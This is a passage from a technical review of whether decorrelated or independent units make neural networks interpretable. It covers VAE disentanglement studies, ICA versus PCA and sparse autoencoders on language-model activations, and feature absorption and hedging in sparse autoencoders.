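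They also found that the target conflicts with the rest of the loss. LeJEPA trains the network to give different views of an image similar embeddings. If the embeddings of an ambiguous image's views point in different directions, the network can bring them closer together by making them shorter. Length then depends on direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on length and direction and tried adding a third penalty on the dependence between them. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet.

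| Penalty | Accuracy | Dependence between length and direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Length, direction and dependence | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Length and direction only | 81.00% | 114.7 |

The most accurate network had the most dependence. Embedding length also served as a confidence score that could identify images unlike the training data. This quantity is easy to understand, but a perfectly isotropic Gaussian code would have removed its connection with the content of the image.

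*Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) changes the target so that the axes do matter. Each unit should follow an independent Gaussian distribution with its negative values set to zero. If the original Gaussian has a mean of zero, each unit is off for half of all images. Most rotations would produce negative values, which the target doesn't allow. The resulting networks had sparse, non-negative units and classified images competitively. These units are better candidates for being readable than LeJEPA's, but neither their sparsity nor the networks' accuracy shows that a person could describe what the units respond to.

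### Penalising total correlation

Researchers who wanted readable units, rather than just accurate networks, spent several years on variational autoencoders (VAEs). For each image, the encoder of a VAE gives every latent unit a mean μ and a variance σ². The network draws a random value from each of these Gaussians, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the values. The loss is the reconstruction error plus

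β × ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

where the sum covers the units. The sum measures how far the encoder's output is from a standard Gaussian. A unit with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every image adds nothing to the loss but carries no information. One with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 2.3β.

An ordinary VAE has a β of one. Higgins and colleagues introduced β-VAE in 2017, using larger values to encourage disentangled units. Averaged over the data, the penalty has three parts:

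- the information that the units carry about the image;
- the total correlation of the units;
- the difference between each unit's overall distribution and a standard Gaussian.

Raising β strengthens all three parts of the penalty, so it also discourages the network from preserving information. Later methods targeted dependence between units more directly. As *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) explains, FactorVAE penalises total correlation using a second network, β-TCVAE separates the three parts, and DIP-VAE penalises covariance.

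Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independence alone is not enough to identify the original sources. Extending the earlier result on nonlinear ICA, they proved that any set of independent continuous sources can be transformed into infinitely many other sets with the same distribution, in which every new variable depends on every source. A method trained only on images therefore needs further assumptions about both the network and the data.

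Such assumptions might still hold in practice, so they trained more than 12,000 networks. They compared six methods at six penalty strengths on seven sets of images with known sources, using 50 random seeds for each combination. They used six metrics to score how well the units matched the sources. One of them, the mutual information gap, measures how much more information the best unit carries about a source than the second-best unit does.

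On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, so a lucky run with a poor setting could beat an unlucky run with a good one. The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without knowing the sources. Settings chosen using one metric and data set, then applied to another metric and data set, produced a network at least as good as a randomly chosen one 54.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

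The penalties did not always make the units less dependent either. Researchers usually treat the means μ as the representation, but most of these methods penalise dependence between the random values drawn around the means. As the penalty became stronger, the total correlation of the drawn values generally fell while that of the means rose. Added noise can produce this effect. For example, if two means each have variance 0.1 and their correlation is 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each, the drawn values have a correlation of only 0.09. If the means and noise are Gaussian, the total correlation is 0.006 bits for the drawn values and 1.2 bits for the means.

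This weakens the study as a test of Barlow's principle, because many of the networks lacked the property they were trained to have. The exception was one version of DIP-VAE, which penalises the covariance of the means and kept their total correlation low. The study did not have people judge the units, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of it, adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one metric but not by another.

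### Why some units match the sources anyway

VAEs sometimes represent each source with its own unit, but independence may not be the reason. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, point out that the ideal VAE loss does not change when the latent space rotates. The usual version does change because its encoder adds noise to each unit separately, a design engineers adopted largely for convenience.

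Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the effect with a linear decoder that has two latent units. A change of one in the first unit moves the output by 7.1, and the same change in the second moves it by 1.7. The network has a fixed total amount of precision, so it allocates most of it to the first unit, where noise would cause more error. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the units move the output by 5.5 and 4.7, and the network has to keep both fairly precise. The lowest possible error from noise more than doubles, from 24.5 to 52.4.

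The loss therefore favours units whose effects on the output are orthogonal and unequal in size. PCA also finds orthogonal directions of unequal variance, and VAEs do something similar around each image. These directions can match the sources if the sources happen to differ in how much they change the image.

To test this explanation, the researchers let the encoder add correlated noise, which removes the preference for particular axes. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes that vary in size, rotation and position, the average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) instead made small changes to the images that preserved the sources but disturbed the pattern of variance. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the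 sources, while a method that was not based on VAEs did as well as before.

Recent work on normalizing flows supports this view. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that learns to turn data into variables with a chosen distribution, usually independent Gaussians. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) shows that a flow's loss contains the same total-correlation term as a VAE's. But flows do not generally disentangle the sources, so the term cannot explain why VAEs do. The paper's proposed alternative relies on orthogonality rather than independence.

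Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Granularity*, found that VAEs that penalise total correlation also tend to disentangle only features of low complexity. If that holds generally, success in disentangling the position of a simple shape may not carry over to the more complicated concepts people want to find in large networks.

### Correlated sources

The standard test images contain every combination of their sources equally often, which favours methods that seek independent units. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the more realistic example of foot length and height. Taller people tend to have longer feet, but one can still imagine changing either alone.

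Suppose height and foot length are Gaussian, with unit variance and a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference are independent, so a penalty on total correlation would favour one unit for overall size and another for foot length relative to height. A person could describe both units, but neither represents height or foot length alone. Träuble and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, a VAE whose latent distribution has independent units can match data from dependent sources perfectly only if its units mix the sources.

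They trained 4,260 networks to see whether this happened in practice. In one set of images, large objects tended to appear at certain viewing angles. Even the best-scoring of 180 networks trained on strongly correlated images had two units that mixed size and angle. One unit followed the main trend and the other followed the smaller deviations from it, much like the units for size and proportion. By contrast, networks that minimise energy under non-negativity can keep correlated sources apart as long as the sources' extreme combinations occur.

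A few labels were enough to correct the units after training. Training the network on pairs of images that shared some sources also helped. Both remedies add information about the sources instead of strengthening the independence requirement.

Training features to be independent conflicts with representing correlated attributes accurately, even when every attribute is labelled. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) assigned each attribute its own subspace and trained the network to minimise the mutual information between subspaces. This reduced performance when attributes were correlated, because accurate subspaces have to be correlated too. Penalising only the dependence that remains once an attribute is known worked better, and the networks then stayed accurate when the correlations changed.

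### What people could do with the units

All these results rest on metrics. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people understood the units. Each user saw a target image and a second image produced by a decoder, and had to make the second match the target by changing the decoder's latent units with sliders or buttons. Someone who understood the units should know which slider to move, and in which direction.

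The first tests used artificial data with known sources, so the researchers could check whether a common disentanglement metric agreed with people's performance. On dSprites, users completed 15% of the tasks with a plain autoencoder, 51% with a VAE and 75% with a decoder whose units were the true sources. The three models scored 0.14, 0.40 and 1.00 on the metric. The models ranked in the same order on a second data set, made up of curves. This agreement makes the metric-based studies more relevant to interpretability, although it covers only three models per data set.

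The main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 105 users recruited online, 15 per model. The table shows the results for models with five continuous latent units. Users rated difficulty from 1 to 7, and the last column gives each model's reconstruction error on new images.

| Model | Tasks completed | Difficulty | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 | 15.5 |
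| VAE | 40% | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 | 20.8 |

InfoGAN, a generator trained in competition with another network, learns to separate the digit from its style without labels. The labelled model had an extra unit for choosing the digit.

The best evidence for an independence penalty is that people did better with the β-TCVAE than with an ordinary VAE. But the differences are uncertain, because only 15 people used each model. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests and set a strict significance threshold of 0.00011. Even the larger gap in completion between the plain autoencoder and the labelled model (p = 0.0006) did not meet it.

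The β-TCVAE also had the highest reconstruction error, which suggests that it could produce a narrower range of images. If so, users moving sliders at random would be more likely to find a match. Ross and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the labelled model reconstructed images more accurately and users still had less trouble with it. However, that comparison shows the value of labels more than the value of independence.

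Ten students also described the models aloud as they used them. Eight found the β-TCVAE easier to understand than the plain autoencoder, and nine found it harder than the labelled model. Several gave the β-TCVAE's units names such as "3-5-6" or "6-7", because moving the slider changed one digit into another. They agreed more often on names for the labelled model's units, such as "rotation" and "thickness".

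The results also depended on the form of the test. In a simpler task, users compared an image with examples to guess whether one hidden unit's value was low, medium or high. This task did not reliably distinguish the models. For the curves, users were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and only 65% with the true sources. Some said they had matched pictures without trying to understand the units. How well users predict a unit's value may therefore be a poor measure of whether they understand it.

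### Concepts chosen in advance

If decorrelation leaves the rotation of the axes open, people can choose it. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, added a layer to an image classifier that whitens the activations and aligns their axes with known concepts. They report that the layer did not reduce accuracy and made it easier to follow how the network learns concepts from layer to layer. They based these findings on their own experiments, not on a user study.

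The axes get these meanings mainly from the chosen concepts, since whitening alone would not have produced them. Decorrelation may help to keep the concepts apart, but when concepts are correlated, it prevents the units from matching them perfectly. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.8, two decorrelated units can have an average correlation of at most 0.89 with the concepts they represent. For concepts with a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 0.97. This loss is modest for a pair and may be worth accepting if separate axes are easier to use.

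### Decorrelation penalties and monosemantic units

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) applied a decorrelation penalty to Llama language models. They added it to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On a data set about toxic language, the share of one model's responses that GPT-3.5 judged acceptable rose from 44% to 56%. They also argue that the penalty makes units more monosemantic.

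The evidence for that second claim is weak. Yan and colleagues measure decorrelation as one minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs, which compares inputs rather than units. If a layer with two units has the activations (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another, the cosine similarity is zero and the inputs count as fully decorrelated, but the two units have a correlation of −1. Applying the same rotation to every activation vector would change what the units respond to without changing any of the cosine similarities, so the measure cannot show whether single units are monosemantic.

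The researchers also listed the words most strongly associated with prominent units. In a model trained on the toxicity data, the last layer's lists included "killed", "destroyed" and "injured", while the first layer's were mostly word fragments. The researchers judged these lists themselves. Both layers came from a model trained with the penalty, so comparing them does not show whether the penalty made any layer more readable.

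Oursland's experiment of January 2026 comes closer to a direct test, because it removes the decorrelation penalty and keeps the rest of the loss. The network is an autoencoder without a decoder, with one layer of 64 ReLU units trained on MNIST. Oursland treats the output dⱼ of each unit as a distance from a pattern, so that zero means a close match. The loss is

L = −log Σ exp(−dⱼ) − Σ log Var(dⱼ) + ‖Corr(d) − I‖²

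The first term is low when at least one unit matches the image closely. The second prevents units from becoming constant, and the third penalises the squared correlation between every pair of units. The table shows what happened when Oursland removed terms.

| Terms in the loss | Constant units | Sum of squared correlations |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 64 of 64 | – |
| First and second | 0 | 1,875 |
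| All three | 0 | 29 |
| Second and third | 0 | 28 |

With 64 units, the sum would be 4,032 if every pair were perfectly correlated. The sum of 1,875 without the penalty corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.68, and the sum of 29 with the penalty corresponds to about 0.08. Without the penalty, the units were therefore strongly correlated, but they were not the near-copies that Oursland describes. The variance term was enough to keep all of them active.

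The weights of the full model looked like digits, with several versions of each, and Oursland considered all 64 units interpretable. The encoder weights of a standard SAE of the same size looked mostly like noise. A linear classifier identified digits more accurately from the full model's units (93.4%) than from the SAE's (90.3%). But Oursland was the only judge of the weights, and researchers normally read an SAE's features from its decoder rather than its encoder.

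It is also unclear whether each unit stands for one kind of digit. On a typical image, about 47 of the 64 units were at zero, which by Oursland's definition means the image closely matched the patterns of all 47. Isolating the effect of decorrelation would require comparing the weights of the models with and without the penalty. Oursland reports how strongly the units were correlated in both models, but describes the appearance of the weights only for the full model.

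## Comparing PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders on trained language models

Researchers can also compare kinds of units without retraining a network, by recording a language model's activations and rewriting them in different coordinates. The model and the text stay the same, so any difference in interpretability comes from the choice of units. PCA only decorrelates the units, ICA also rotates them to be as non-Gaussian as possible, and an SAE makes them sparse without decorrelating them.

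If decorrelation were enough to make units readable, PCA should do about as well as ICA.

### Automated scores for a small model

Cunningham and colleagues compared the methods on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. They automatically scored 150 units from each method. For each unit, GPT-4 wrote a description from five 64-token passages, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the unit's activations on ten more, five of them chosen because the unit was very active there. Each score therefore depends on only 640 tokens.

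SAE latents had the highest average scores, followed by ICA. PCA, random directions and the model's own coordinates scored lower. The advantage of SAEs shrank in later layers. ICA scored about as well as SAEs in layer 4, and SAEs were barely ahead in the final layer. The researchers used only about four million activations for ICA because it converged slowly, but trained their SAEs on between five million and 50 million.

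An SAE latent is active only above a threshold, whereas a PCA or ICA component is positive for a large share of inputs. To test whether this difference explained the gap in interpretability, the researchers kept only the strongest PCA or ICA components active on each token, matching the average number of active SAE latents. This closed only a small part of the gap. SAEs with fewer latents than the model has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so the latents' interpretability did not depend on an overcomplete dictionary.

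Another test checked whether the units helped to control the model's behaviour. In a sentence where Alice gives a snack to Bob, the researchers tried to make the larger Pythia-410M respond as if the recipient were Vanessa, by replacing the values of a few units. They needed fewer SAE latents than principal components to get equally close to the intended output. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from sparsity.

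Sparse latents also describe an activation more compactly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares PCA with top-k SAEs on nine models, with 64 active units per token for each method in addition to the first principal component. The table shows the share of variance left unexplained in four of the models. The middle column uses the 64 largest components for each token.

| Model | Same 64 components for every token | Largest 64 components for each token | SAE |
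|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74% | 64% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 44% | 21% |

The SAE did better in all nine models. Some of its advantage comes from having more directions, but the result also shows that decorrelated directions do not necessarily give a sparse description.

### Word embeddings with the same covariance

Word embeddings allow a cleaner test of decorrelation. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) compared several sets of axes for the same 300-dimensional embeddings. They took the five words with the highest values on each axis and added an intruder word from elsewhere. Their score is the ratio of the intruder's distance from the five words to the five words' distance from each other, so a score near 1 means the intruder does not stand out.

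| Axes | Score |
|---|---|
| Symmetric whitening | 1.04 |
| PCA | 1.13 |
| Varimax, a rotation used in factor analysis | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

Symmetric whitening, PCA and ICA all decorrelate the data, and once PCA's components are scaled to equal variance, the three sets of axes differ only by a rotation. Decorrelation therefore can't explain why ICA scored highest. Similarly, ICA filters learned from photographs are easy to describe, unlike those from a randomly rotated whitening.

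ICA's axes are also repeatable. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages and found matching axes for topics such as ships and the sea, plants, and meals. They used the matched axes to translate words from English into five languages. With one collection of embeddings, the top-ranked translation was correct 43% of the time for ICA and 2% for PCA. A method trained on known translations reached 79%. Randomly rotating and stretching each language's embeddings did not change ICA's accuracy. This is good evidence that the axes reflect the statistics of language rather than an accident of the training run.

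Musil and Mareček (2022) also had people judge ICA axes in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*. Three annotators saw four words from one end of an axis and one intruder, and had to pick out the intruder. They succeeded in 42% of cases for ICA and 31% for the original word2vec coordinates, where guessing would give 20%. Most ICA components have a meaning at only one end, but the test covered both, so the highest realistic score is well below 100%. Annotators who always found the intruder at one end and guessed at the other would score 60%.

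With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the shares were 46% for ICA, 28% for word2vec and 27% for PCA, so decorrelating the coordinates with PCA made them no more readable on average. Musil and Mareček suggest that PCA concentrates as much information as possible in its first components and leaves the rest as noise. This fits the earlier finding that the leading components of word embeddings are topics and the 100th is a jumble.

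Some ICA components were very specific, such as one for the surnames of famous people called David. Others could be combined meaningfully. For example, the words with the highest product of a "sound" component and an "animals" component included "growl", "barking" and "purr".

### Making ICA work on language models

Few researchers had applied ICA to the activations of language models, partly because standard programs often fail on them. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) fitted ICA to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations per layer from random positions in varied text. They also fitted it to each model's token embeddings, which do not depend on context.

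On language models, a few tokens with very large activations can distort the averages that FastICA uses, and a few directions may never settle. Liu and Han made three changes:

- They scaled every activation to length one before whitening, so that no token could dominate.
- If some directions had not settled within the allowed number of steps, they accepted the layer as long as 95% had, and marked the others as unstable.
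- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers converged with the full number of components.

| | All directions must settle | 95% must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 2 | 6 |
| Activations scaled to length one | 8 | 10 |

The two changes together also reduced the total number of steps by about a fifth. Cunningham and colleagues used a standard program without these changes, so their comparison may have underestimated ICA.

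### Labels for 150 random components

Liu and Han then chose 50 stable components at random from each model and tried to label them. An annotator looked at the text where a component was strongest, proposed a label and wrote prompts to test it, revising the label until it fit the results. For example, one GPT-2 component seemed to respond to video game language. It scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about leaving before dinner.

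| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | No clear label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The annotators could therefore label 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. The most common type, with 54 components, responded mainly to particular words, such as "after". Others depended on more context. One in GPT-2 was active when an article referred to a spokesperson, and one in Gemma was active when a text returned to one of two alternatives it had just introduced.

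A second expert checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts, some written to activate the component and some to leave it inactive. The expert judged 121 labels supported and six partly supported. The expert also made many labels more precise, for example by narrowing "Scientific research, Citation" to the full stop that ends a title in a list of references. But the second expert had seen the first labels, so this check does not show that two people would independently choose the same label.

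A more serious limitation is that Liu and Han labelled only ICA components, not random, PCA or SAE directions, so there is no other success rate to compare with 127 out of 150. The result shows that an expert with good tools can describe most ICA components, but not that they are easier to describe than other directions. Annotators could also keep revising a label until it fitted, which made success easier to achieve. A fairer test would mix all four kinds of direction and hide from the annotators which was which.

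### Probing, perturbation and overlap with SAEs

Liu and Han compared the methods using sparse probing, which measures how well a few units can detect a concept. Averaged over eight data sets and two layers of each model, ICA was competitive with publicly released SAEs and consistently better than PCA. When ICA keeps the full number of dimensions, its components contain the same information as PCA's, so its advantage over PCA must come from concentrating the information about a concept in fewer units. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also did better than SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries.

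Targeted probe perturbation removes the units for one concept and checks whether other concepts survive. ICA did better than the public SAEs at small and medium numbers of removed units, but SAEs caught up, and sometimes overtook ICA, at larger numbers. Removing more units puts ICA at a disadvantage, because a given number of units is a much larger share of an ICA basis than of an SAE's dictionary. These results are weaker evidence than those from sparse probing, because Chanin found that perturbation scores hardly track how well an SAE recovers true features.

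ICA and SAEs find some of the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE direction with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign. For the randomly chosen GPT-2 components, the best match ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with a median of 0.44. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. The typical match is therefore well above chance, but some components have no counterpart in the SAE. The figures for Gemma and Qwen were similar.

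The GPT-2 component for "after" had a typical overlap of 0.44, and its nearest SAE latent was the most active latent on the component's strongest example. In the three examples with the lowest overlap, one from each model, the nearest latent was inactive.

The methods also differ in how long their units stay active. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, one ICA component became active at "bank" and stayed active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". SAE latents more often peaked at a single word. ICA may therefore be better at finding topics that last a whole phrase, while SAEs can offer far more units for specific details.

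### High kurtosis and narrow context

ICA looks for non-Gaussian directions, but Cunningham and colleagues found only a weak relationship between non-Gaussianity and interpretability. They report the correlation between a unit's kurtosis and its automated interpretability score as 0.24 in their text and 0.15 in their table. Even at 0.24, kurtosis would account for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

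Among the components that Liu and Han labelled, the relationship seems strongest at low excess kurtosis. Ten of the 150 have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and only one of these received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. One would expect this from Comon's theorem, since ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources.

Above that level, higher kurtosis does not reliably mean a clearer label. For example, a Gemma component for British public information received a high-confidence label with an excess kurtosis of only 6.8, while a Qwen component at 184 received a low-confidence label because it seemed to respond to a memorised piece of code.

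Components with higher kurtosis also tended to need less context. Liu and Han took the examples where each component was strongest, removed the preceding text, and restored it one token at a time until the component was again among the 15 strongest. They counted the tokens needed, including the current one, up to a limit of 11. The rank correlations between kurtosis and this count were between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models.

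A person or a language model can easily explain a component from a few examples if it responds to one word, but a component that depends on an earlier paragraph is harder to explain, even if it has a single clear meaning. Automated scores may therefore be higher for high-kurtosis components partly because those components respond to narrower features.

Rare activation also raises kurtosis, whatever a unit responds to. The "after" component has an excess kurtosis of 298, the value for an on-off unit that is on for about one token in 300. Detectors for single words are easy to label, but they are not necessarily the most important part of what the model represents.

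### From non-Gaussian to independent

Despite its name, independent component analysis (ICA) returns the least Gaussian directions it can find whether or not independent sources exist, so its success is not necessarily evidence for Barlow's ideal of independent units. Liu and Han measured how non-Gaussian their components were, but not how much dependence remained between them. Daubechies and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about ICA's success with brain scans.

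If ICA's units are more readable than PCA's, the comparison also can't show whether this is because they are more independent or because each is close to zero on most tokens and large on a few. Any rotation of whitened data that lowers total correlation also makes the components less Gaussian overall, so an ideal form of ICA would always increase independence and non-Gaussianity together.

One way to separate these explanations is to check whether people can read ICA components that are still dependent. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) measured this dependence in word embeddings. For two components with unit variance, it calculated the average of sᵢ²sⱼ², which is 1 if the components are independent.

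| First component | Second component | Average of sᵢ²sⱼ² |
|---|---|---|
| "dna", "proteins" | "acid", "hydrogen" | 2.32 |
| "greek", "athens" | "goddess", "gods" | 2.00 |
| "dishes", "sauce" | "beer", "ale" | 1.93 |
| "dishes", "sauce" | "statesman", "philosopher" | 0.99 |

The corresponding figure is 1.64 for the earlier example of two image filters that share the contrast of a scene. Some ICA components of word embeddings are therefore more dependent than those filters by this measure, even though the components have zero covariance.

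Components that remain dependent on each other tend to be related in meaning. "Ribose" has high values on both the DNA and acid components, and "Hephaestus" on both the Greek and gods components. Oyama and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini which of two components was closer in meaning to a given one. It chose the component with the strongest remaining dependence on the given one 69% of the time, and one with little dependence 27% of the time.

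Readable units therefore do not have to be independent. Components for DNA and for acids both make sense to a person, but they are dependent because biochemistry involves both. Removing that dependence would require changing what at least one of them responds to. The measure captures only one kind of dependence and does not give an amount in bits. Barlow's principle would also need the more independent components to be easier to read, which Oyama and colleagues did not test.

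No comparable measurement exists for Liu and Han's components, but their examples suggest that related ones are active together. At the word "bank" in GPT-2, the five strongest components in one layer included one for finance and another for currencies.

### Readable latents in untrained networks

All these comparisons assume that readable units reveal something a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this assumption by training SAEs on Pythia models that had learned nothing, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some models still had their initial weights from before training. In others, the researchers had replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance.

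For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that tokens no longer had consistent representations, and scores fell almost to chance.

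The control helps explain the result. A random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, and most words are rare. If activations are a sparse sum of word directions, multiplying the activations by a random matrix changes the directions but leaves the sum just as sparse. An SAE can recover some of those directions, and people can interpret them because they correspond to words. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their input sparser, and they left open whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more.

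Trained and random models did differ in what their latents responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract features. In random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. The researchers claim that average scores can fail to show such differences, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

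This result makes a high score weak evidence about which features a network learns. A latent for the word "after" could come from the text alone, so Barlow's principle could predict it without predicting anything about learning. The same applies to ICA, because more than a third of Liu and Han's random components responded mainly to particular words, and Liu and Han did not repeat the analysis on a randomised model. Components that track a spokesperson or a choice between two alternatives are better candidates for learned features, because they depend on how the model combines words.

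SAEs can also miss real features, even in data that suit Barlow's ideal. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on their artificial data, which have 3,200 independent and sparse features. When all the features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (batch top-k found three). When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

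## Making sparse autoencoder latents less dependent

Most SAE designs failed to recover the artificial features that Korznikov and colleagues used, even though those features were independent. Many features of real text depend on one another, which gives training more ways to fail. Several groups have therefore tried to reduce dependence, either among the activations an SAE receives or between its latents, and then measured interpretability. This may not help, because readable latents can be more dependent than less readable ones.

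### A parent feature and a child feature

Suppose that out of every 100 tokens, 5 refer to beagles, 20 refer to other dogs and 75 don't refer to dogs. Suppose also that a language model represents "dog" and "beagle" with orthogonal unit vectors. On a beagle token both features have a strength of 1, so the activation is the sum of the two vectors. "Dog" is the parent feature and "beagle" is the child, because "beagle" is never active without "dog".

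An SAE with two latents can reconstruct all 100 tokens perfectly in two ways. It can give each feature its own latent, or the "beagle" latent can absorb the "dog" direction, so that the "dog" latent stays off whenever a beagle appears.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that activate the "dog" latent | 25 | 20 |
| Tokens that activate the "beagle" latent | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of the latents' strengths | 30 | 27.1 |
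| Correlation between the latents' on-off states | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Total correlation | 0.106 bits | 0.017 bits |

The sparsity penalty favours absorption because it lowers the sum of the activation strengths. Barlow's principle favours it too, because absorption has the lowest total correlation of all the ways to represent the three cases with two on-off units. The units can't be completely independent, since independent units would sometimes produce a fourth combination. As with "nurse" and "woman", accurate latents for the two concepts have to be dependent.

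If beagles were the only exception, a person could learn to read the first latent as "dogs other than beagles", but real gaps are harder to guess. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of a latent that seems to track cities in the United States but stays off for New York and Detroit. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured these gaps in public SAEs for Gemma models, using latents for the first letter of a word, and found more of them in wider and sparser SAEs.

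### Too few latents

If the SAE has only one latent and that latent represents "dog" alone, it reconstructs the 20 tokens for other dogs perfectly but misses the "beagle" part of the 5 beagle tokens, for an average squared error of 0.05 per token. But if the encoder and decoder share their weights and have no biases, the best direction is "dog" plus about 0.24 of "beagle". This lowers the error to 0.038, because the better reconstruction of the beagle tokens outweighs small new errors on the other 20.

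Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. They trained a one-latent SAE on artificial data with the same probabilities, and its "beagle" component was about a quarter the size of its "dog" component. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the mixture does not make the latent active more often.

They also changed how the two features were related:

- When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder's constant term picked up some of the other feature.
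- When they were positively correlated without a hierarchy, the latent mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty and not under a strong one.
- When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference.

With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly in the two correlated cases. Correlation alone is therefore harmless if there are enough latents, but a hierarchy still causes absorption.

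Nobody knows how many features a language model has, but even very wide SAEs seem to miss some. To look for hedging, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new latents now represented, the old latents' directions should change as they lost those parts. They measured this change in SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents and subtracted the change that random directions would produce. Every SAE showed some hedging, and those with 4,096 latents or fewer showed much more.

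This makes absorption hard to fix. Matryoshka SAEs have to reconstruct each activation from small groups of their latents as well as from the full set. The general latents in the small groups then have to reconstruct the activation without the specific ones, which reduces absorption. But the smallest groups are themselves narrow SAEs, so hedging increases.

### The wrong number of active latents

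An SAE can also mix correlated features when too few of its latents are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data from 50 orthogonal features with random correlations, about 11 of them active at a time. A batch top-k SAE with an average of 11 active latents learned the features exactly. An SAE with an average of 5 mixed them, but its squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for the true directions under the same limit.

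They proved that when the limit is too low, the true directions are not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from them. In a smaller test with an average of 2 active features, a limit of 1.8 caused latents to mix features even though the SAE started from the correct solution. Each latent added positive amounts of features that tended to occur with its own feature and negative amounts of features that tended not to. A latent for French poetry might therefore include a negative amount of the "Harry Potter" feature.

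Setting the limit too high also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct. An SAE recovered if its limit started too high and came down to 11 during training, but not fully if the limit started too low.

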